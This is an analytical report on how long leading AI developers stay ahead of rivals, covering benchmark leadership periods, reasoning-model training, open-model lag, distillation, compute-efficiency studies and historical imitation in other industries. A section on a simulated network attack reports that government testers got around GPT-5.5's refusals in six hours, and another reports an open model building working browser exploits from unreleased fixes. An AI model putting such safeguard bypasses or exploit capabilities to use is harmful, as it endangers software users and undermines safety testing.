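In data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, one OpenAI model replaced another in eight of the 17 changes of leader after GPT-4. Joining consecutive leaders from the same developer gives much longer periods:

| Developer in first place | Period | Days |
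|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February to 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April to 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June to 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 to 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March to 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April to 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November to 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 180 |
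| Anthropic | 9 June to 3 September 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 3 September to 9 November 2026 | 67 |

The median is 78 days, or about 11 weeks, and OpenAI was in first place for three-quarters of the whole time. (The September data put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later than Epoch's earlier count does, which would make OpenAI's 194 days 200.)

A developer can also stay in first place with new models while rivals match its old ones. A more direct measure is the time until another organisation's model equals the record-setter's score. For some models it is much longer than the time at the top:

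| Model | Days until a better model from anyone | Days until an equal from another organisation |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 96 | 130 |
| o1, December 2024 | 98 | 98 |
| o3, April 2025 | 55 | 216 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 61 | 103 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 49 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 47 | 47 |

The median time to a match across all 17 record-setters in the September data was 86 days, a quarter of GPT-4's lead.

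The time it takes rivals to catch up can shrink even when the capability gap stays the same. According to Epoch, the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by about 14 points a year afterwards. A rival that is 5 points behind and improving as fast as the leader needs 10 months to reach the leader's present score at the old rate, but just over 4 months at the new one.

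### Scores too close to rank

Some of these leads depend on score differences too small to trust. When Epoch counted the leaders in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still first with 161.29, ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 with 161.00. In the September data, after Epoch re-estimated the scores, Claude Fable 5 had 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.71. OpenAI's third long period in first place ended on 9 June according to the later scores, but had not ended according to the earlier ones. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that Claude Fable 5 was the better model is only about 60%, even using the later scores.

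The effect on o3 is larger. In the June figures, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 both score 147.10, so xAI matched o3 after 84 days. In the September figures, Grok 4 is 0.15 points short, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first to match o3, after 216 days. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. If the announced version was as good as the released one, the lead was 201 days by the June figures or 333 days by the September figures.

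In November 2026 Epoch changed its method so it could estimate the chance that one model is better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Counting a change of leader only when that chance is above, say, 90% would make some of these leads considerably longer.

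### The record in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra took first place in early September 2026. By October, it was tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the closest Google had come to the leaders since February. If a tie counts as a match, Astra's lead lasted 19 days, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

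Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on 9 November. Its gain of about 5 points was the largest since o1's, so each new leader's gain isn't always smaller than the last. Epoch's trend for reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, predicted about 168 by that date, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, an Epoch study, indicates that these two models then had the top two places on the index. Other tests disagree about which is better:

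- On a rival index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.
- The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable 5.2 leads that index only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62.
- Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

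By early December, whether OpenAI had matched Fable 5.2 in eight days or not at all therefore depended on the test.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes a long series of working steps before it answers. Earlier models could do this on request, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 good at it. OpenAI reported that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to work on each question. The company didn't publish the algorithm, and it showed users only a summary of the steps, partly to protect its competitive position.

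The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online 69 days later. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. The central part works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same mathematics or programming problem.
2. A simple program checks each one, by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
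3. Each answer receives a score relative to its group, *A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *r* is its reward, *m* the group's average reward and *s* the standard deviation.
4. Training makes the steps in answers with positive scores more likely and those in answers with negative scores less likely.

If one answer in a group of four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that already solves some of the problems.

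DeepSeek first applied this training to its existing language model without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later said R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, compared with about $6 million for the language model it started from. A company that already had a good language model could therefore add reasoning cheaply once it knew the method.

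On the same contest, the finished R1 scored 79.8%, and DeepSeek reported 79.2% for o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, between o1-preview at 135.8 and the full o1 at 142.7. DeepSeek thus matched OpenAI's first reasoning models in 130 days, but Google was the first to match the full o1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

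DeepSeek had part of the idea before OpenAI announced o1, having published the group scoring method in a February 2024 paper on a mathematics model. But it may have learned from o1 that training on a much larger scale would work so well, and the dates don't show how much DeepSeek's earlier work and o1 each contributed.

OpenAI's actual lead was also much longer than the 130 days visible to outsiders. If it kept o1 secret for ten months, as Buck and Anders estimate, it had a working reasoning model about 14 months before R1 came out.

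### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network to measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack, and Anthropic withheld the model from general release.

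OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it could also complete the attack, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Epoch dates Mythos Preview to April as well, so the two announcements were at most about three weeks apart. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in that time, so it must have been well on its way to the same ability before it heard of Anthropic's result. This is much better evidence for the in-the-air view than R1, which DeepSeek released four months after learning of o1.

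GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview closely but not exactly in cybersecurity. Transformer describes it as perhaps slightly worse at carrying out a full attack, though AISI considered it the most capable model on individual cyber tasks. On a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index, Mythos Preview scores 165 and GPT-5.5 scores 162.

Anthropic's decision to withhold its model therefore kept such abilities from the public for only a few weeks. OpenAI relied on GPT-5.5 to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. AISI's testers found a way around the refusals in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly check the final version.

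### Mathematics from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. OpenAI had claimed in September that the same model solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors.

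Existing benchmarks couldn't measure how far ahead this model was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's released model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, so a better model had almost no room to score higher.

Anthropic had the nearest thing to a match by late November, and Google had also begun announcing proofs. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A week before that post, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi had called the Riemann result a "claimed" proof. A computer can confirm that each step follows from the last, but people still have to check that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis.

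If the proof is correct, Anthropic produced a result of comparable importance about seven weeks after OpenAI's release. But one proof, written with a mathematician's help, doesn't show that Claude could have produced hundreds of results across many fields. Rivals have little reason to prove the same theorems again, and now that the manuscripts are public, a later model that did so might have learned the proofs in training. A fair comparison would give both models the same new unsolved problems, with equal time and help. Without one, it isn't known whether or when OpenAI's lead ended.

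### Leads in a single ability

A company can have a longer lead in one ability than overall scores show. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of up to a million tokens, when OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000. OpenAI first offered a million in April 2025, with GPT-4.1. Google was ahead of OpenAI for 14 months, longer than GPT-4's lead over all its rivals.

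Long windows need a lot of computation because standard attention compares every token with every other. A window of a million tokens takes about 61 times as many comparisons as one of 128,000. But other developers were closer to Google than the gap suggests. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released small open models with million-token windows in the same week as Google's announcement. Anthropic said in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could also take more than a million tokens, though it offered most customers 200,000. Google's lead was partly in making long windows good and cheap enough to sell. Window size alone doesn't show how well a model uses the text. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a million-token window for Fable 5.2, with no extra charge for long inputs.

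Anthropic's lead in software engineering is a more recent example. When GPT-6 Astra took first place on the general index, Lee gave it a score of 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In late November, Kan and colleagues still called OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, bad at software engineering.

Other leads in single abilities are hard to track because companies choose different tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's 29.8%. Eight days later, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 79 to 75 on Artificial Analysis's robotics benchmark. OpenAI may have closed a large gap in that time, or the two benchmarks may measure different skills.

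### How far open models trail

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights outsiders can download, take longer than rivals with closed models to match a record. Epoch's September data give these waits:

| Closed model | First open-weight model to equal it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |
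| o3, April 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8 months |

Companies may estimate a shorter lag than Epoch's index shows. DeepSeek said that V4, which it released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the leading models, but OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored higher on the index more than eight months earlier.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better. It came out in July 2026, only four and a half months after the best closed models had passed its score. By 1 September no other open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to six months. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months in October. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, just below GPT-5.5, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only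 a few tests.

An open model can do serious damage even when it is this far behind. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome.

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated in April 2026 that American companies were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and attributed the lead to the American companies having roughly ten times as much computing power. The newsletter argued that even a lead this short is valuable because it gives American companies and the government time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities.

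### Distillation and hiring

In the R1 paper, DeepSeek measured how much distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can help a follower. Starting from an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, DeepSeek reached 47.0% on the school mathematics contest with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it trained the model on examples written largely by R1 instead. A follower with a small model could therefore gain more from copying a better model's reasoning than from using that model's training method. OpenAI had made such copying harder by hiding o1's full reasoning.

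There is less evidence about how much distillation has helped companies catch up with the leaders. After Kimi K3's release, senior American officials accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained the model on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Access to those chips would be a separate reason for its success. OpenAI evidently takes the threat of distillation seriously, since it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2.

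Rivals also can't catch up through distillation until the better model is available. Distillation can't explain how OpenAI matched Mythos Preview, which was not on general release and which Anthropic had announced only weeks before. Rivals can't use it to copy OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model either, except by training on the manuscripts.

Companies can also catch up through people who already know how to build a better model, such as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic. In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory. Meta's best model at the time, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0 on Epoch's index. By April 2026, the leading models had first beaten that score 19 months earlier. Meta then released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6 and was less than five months behind the leading models. The new staff probably helped, but Meta was also spending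 enormous sums on chips, so its recovery doesn't show how much time the hiring saved.

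## Studies of what slows imitation

The history of a single system rarely shows why rivals took so long to match it, because several possible causes are usually present at once. Studies that compare hundreds of models or industrial products can at least estimate the effect of each cause separately.

### Compute and know-how in 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of a model's performance comes from the size of its training run and how much from methods that only its developer has. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Most were openly released variants of a much smaller number of base models. They fitted the equation

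ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

where

- *y* is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is 0 at a score of 50% and keeps rising as the score approaches 100%;
- *β*₀ is a constant;
- *c* is the training compute, calculated as six operations per weight per token, and *β* is the gain from ten times as much of it;
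- *δ* is shared progress, which is the same for all models released in the same period (the study has three, each nine months to a year long);
- *ν* is the developer effect, or "secret sauce", which is the same for all of one developer's models;
- *ε* is whatever remains, and so belongs to the individual model.

The estimate of *β* is 0.789. A model that scores 50% would therefore score about 69% with ten times the compute.

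Dividing any of the other effects by *β* gives the equivalent change in compute, as a power of ten. Shared progress between the first period and the last is 0.692, and 0.692 / 0.789 is 0.877. A developer in late 2024 therefore needed about 7.5 times (10^0.877) less compute than one in early 2023 to get the same score. The figure for the middle period is almost identical, which suggests that nearly all of this progress came before mid-2024.

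By the same conversion, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues then worked out how much each factor contributes to the differences between models. They added the factors to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences and developer effects about 14%, while 47% remains specific to individual models. In their summary, they give the developers' share as 14–18%, though it reaches 34% in one of the smaller groups they tested.

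They also report that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That figure comes from a different calculation, which covers only two models. They took the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and split each one's score into parts. Compute made up 77% of the first and 88% of the second. The change from one to the other is easier to interpret:

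| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

According to Mertens and colleagues, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, more than enough to explain the whole improvement between the two models. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant at the frontier without better access to compute. This fits Cottier's study of GPT-3, which also ranked compute as the biggest obstacle for rivals.

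### Whether a secret could still last

The study is weak evidence that the leading laboratories have no secrets worth keeping for long, mainly because it has the least information about the companies most likely to have such secrets. It estimates that OpenAI used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 550 times, so OpenAI could have had an enormous advantage in method or none at all. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise.

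These companies don't publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Its figures imply that GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 190 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 is a tenth of that, and the rest of the equation stays the same, compute contributed 2.1 to the improvement instead of 2.9, which is still more than any other factor. GPT-4.5 would then look much less inefficient, at −0.5 instead of −1.3.

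When Mertens and colleagues left out the models with these estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the final top scorer, and compute was again the largest contributor, at +1.5. The figures for this check are inconsistent. The four parts sum to 1.2, the rise between the two scores is 1.8, and the printed total is 2.5.

The equation also gives each developer a single efficiency number for the whole two and a half years, so it doesn't measure how long any developer stayed ahead. A company that kept one powerful secret throughout would get the same number as one that lost each secret within months but always had a new one.

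These gaps can be roughly converted into time. Shared progress was 7.5-fold over the 19 or 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, small developers would need almost two years to make up a tenfold disadvantage. The best estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI differ by a factor of only about 1.5, or about four months of progress. That difference may mean very little given the errors in the estimates, but it is close to the length of recent leads.

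Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. The ten included o1, whose training method is one of the best-documented cases of secrecy from the period. When the ten were included, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, but it was still the largest factor.

Some of what the study counts as a developer's efficiency may come from distillation. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro was Nvidia's Minitron 4B. It used a fiftieth as much compute as Google's Flan-UL2, the first model to reach that score. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained and then distilling the larger model into it, and the study counts only the compute for the distillation. Microsoft's high score may have a similar explanation, since its Phi models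 learned largely from text written by other models.

Compute and know-how are also hard to separate at the largest scale. A company needs skilled engineers to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one training run, but in the equation the result of their work appears as an effect of compute. Two companies with equal budgets might not both be able to complete the same run.

### How soon a follower can manage with less compute

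A company with fewer chips than the leader can wait until better methods and data bring the leader's result within reach. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the leader used *r* times as much compute as the follower has, the wait in years is

*t* = log *r* / log *g*

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, *r* is 10. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, the wait is one year. If the follower also doubles its compute every year, the gap closes by a factor of 20 a year and the wait drops to about nine months.

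The difficulty is that nobody knows *g* well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates, including an influential one by Ho and colleagues (2024) that covers models from 2012 to 2023. The waits below come from putting those estimates into the formula:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times (1.5–64) | 25 months (7–68) |
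| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (2–50) | 15 months (7–40) |
| Epoch AI, the author's best guess | 10 times (2–50) | 12 months (7–40) |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), overall guess | 20 times (2–200) | 9 months (5–40) |

The ranges mix 80% and 95% intervals. Estimates in newer work still vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Tadepalli (October 2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that estimates from different sources disagreed by a factor of ten.

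The fastest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He took a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index. For each score, he fitted a line through the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A weighted average of the lines showed the compute needed to reach a given score falling by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median line showed a factor of 16.

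Many of these lines depend on very few models. Scher's individual estimates of efficiency improvement range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The highest is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach, using a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Anthropic can't have invented that much efficiency in a week, so the line partly measures how inefficient Grok 3 was. Epoch AI describes a similarly misleading comparison, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute, a rate that would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement (5¹²) over a year.

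In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were largely responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong. He still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and partly because reasoning models use more computation when they answer. But he agreed that threefold a year was too low. Scher forecast that the requirement for one DeepSeek model's score would fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah forecast about 13-fold.

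Scher's own check on the trend involves a later model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months later, it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year, the formula predicts a gap of 7.1 months. But Alibaba made both models, so the second team already had the first team's data and experience. The newer model also wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests, so Alibaba had moved some of the computation from training to use.

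The compute needed to match a model fell more slowly in one case between rivals. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within half a point of GPT-4 on Epoch's index with a seventh of the compute. That is a fall by a factor of about 4.7 a year over the 15 months since GPT-4's release, but 2.9 a year over the 22 months since OpenAI finished training it. Measuring from release makes catching up look faster than it was, because it leaves out the seven months when OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but not released it.

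Better methods may also help a small follower less than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers with LSTMs, the type of network most language models used before 2017. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Over that range, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the benefit by about 2.6. At that rate, a follower training at a tenth of the leader's scale would get less than half the benefit from the same discovery. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the scale of any current leader, so the pattern may not continue.

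The same paper attributes 72% of the progress it measured to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to DeepMind's Chinchilla finding about how to balance model size and training data. Researchers published both ideas, so rivals could use them without having to rediscover or steal them. The measurements don't cover improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's author thinks account for most of the recent gains. Companies keep their data much more private than they kept those two ideas.

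### How long industrial rivals take

Economists have studied imitation in other industries since long before anyone sold a language model. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 senior research managers in 130 American lines of business. They asked how long a capable competitor would need to duplicate another firm's innovation well enough to affect the market. The table shows how many lines of business had their median answer in each range, for new products without a patent:

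| Time to duplicate | Major new product | Typical new product |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 3 | 18 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 22 | 67 |
| 1 to 3 years | 89 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 years | 12 | 4 |
| More than 5 years | 1 | 1 |
| Not possible in time | 2 | 0 |

By this standard, the 14 or 15 months that customers waited for an alternative to GPT-3 were normal for a major product. The median of 86 days for recent record-setting language models is very short. Many of those models improved only slightly on the previous record-holder, so the "typical" column is a fairer comparison, but even in that column most industries needed at least six months.

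Managers also rated ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective):

| Protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Patents to prevent duplication | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The learning curve describes how a firm gets better at making something as it makes more of it. Secrecy works better for processes than for products because customers can buy a product and take it apart. Customers can use a language model sold online but never see how the company trained it. Secrecy is therefore more effective for these models than for most products, although distillation weakens that protection.

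Levin and colleagues found almost no relation between how long imitation took and how well lead time protected an innovation. They explain that a firm can profit from being first even when copying is quick and cheap. A short lead in AI can therefore be valuable if the company uses it to win customers.

The survey is limited because it records managers' opinions, which varied a lot within each industry, and because it left out firms without publicly traded securities, which excluded most start-ups. The economist Edwin Mansfield led two studies of more specific questions.

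In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Mansfield (1985) used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Levin and colleagues point out that copying should take at least as long as finding out, which is consistent with their own figures of one to three years for major innovations. AI laboratories that publish give rivals the details on the day of the announcement. DeepMind did so for AlphaGo Zero, and rivals still took months to match it, a delay that secrecy doesn't explain.

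Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) found that imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator on average, and took about 70% as long. The managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues gave similar answers. For a major unpatented product, their most common estimate was 51–75% of the innovator's research cost, followed by 76–100%. AI imitators have often spent a much smaller share. Cottier estimates that Meta's computing for its copy of GPT-3 cost about 12% as much as OpenAI's for the original. Computing was the most expensive part of the project, and it had become several times cheaper in the two years Meta waited. Few industrial imitators can save so much by waiting.

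Managers typically thought that three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. Roughly that many companies trained a model on GPT-4's scale in the summer of 2024. The managers rated their own research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of hiring the rival's staff. But in 43 of the 130 industries, they rated hiring and conversation at least as useful for learning about new processes. Frontier AI probably resembles those industries, because many researchers have moved between the leading companies.

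Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry*, measured the time between the first sale of a new product and the arrival of competitors for 46 major innovations. That gap fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986, so AI's short leads continue a trend much older than deep learning. But competitors could enter these markets with inferior products, so the figures understate how long the innovator had the best one.

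Published ideas can still spread slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long a company's research takes to influence others. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for scientific work and 4.8 years for technology. AI programmers have been much quicker to take up results that excited them, such as AlphaGo Zero. A citation study also includes ordinary papers, most of which people feel no urgency to use.

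### Skill that documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't fully write down, often because they don't know which of their habits matter. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied it in British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and descriptions of it were in print.

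None of the laboratories Collins studied built a working laser from published descriptions alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and contact with a go-between who had only read or heard about the laser was not enough. Builders did not at first know to mention some details, including that a certain wire had to be short.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a similar argument about a much larger project. It draws on interviews with bomb designers, who said their work depended on judgement that took years to acquire. The United States built the first atomic bomb about three years after starting the Manhattan Project in 1942. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later, in August 1949, although spies had given it a detailed description of the American plutonium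 bomb. Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, despite having sent scientists to work on the American project.

These dates don't prove that missing skill caused the delay, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years however good the instructions are. A shortage of chips can delay an AI developer in much the same way. In both fields, it is hard to say how long the work would have taken with enough plutonium or chips.

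Facebook's attempt to rebuild AlphaGo Zero resembles the laser case more closely, since the team had a detailed paper but still had to discover missing settings and practical problems on its own. The resemblance is only partial, because other groups, such as the volunteers behind Leela Zero, succeeded from papers without known help from the original developers.

Much of an AI laboratory's practical skill ends up in software, which makes it easier to pass on. A physicist who finds out how long a wire should be has to tell the next builder, who may then get something else wrong, whereas a programmer who finds a way to keep training stable writes it into the code. Anyone who gets the code benefits without needing to understand it. If the developer also releases the weights, users need almost none of that skill unless they want to train a better system.
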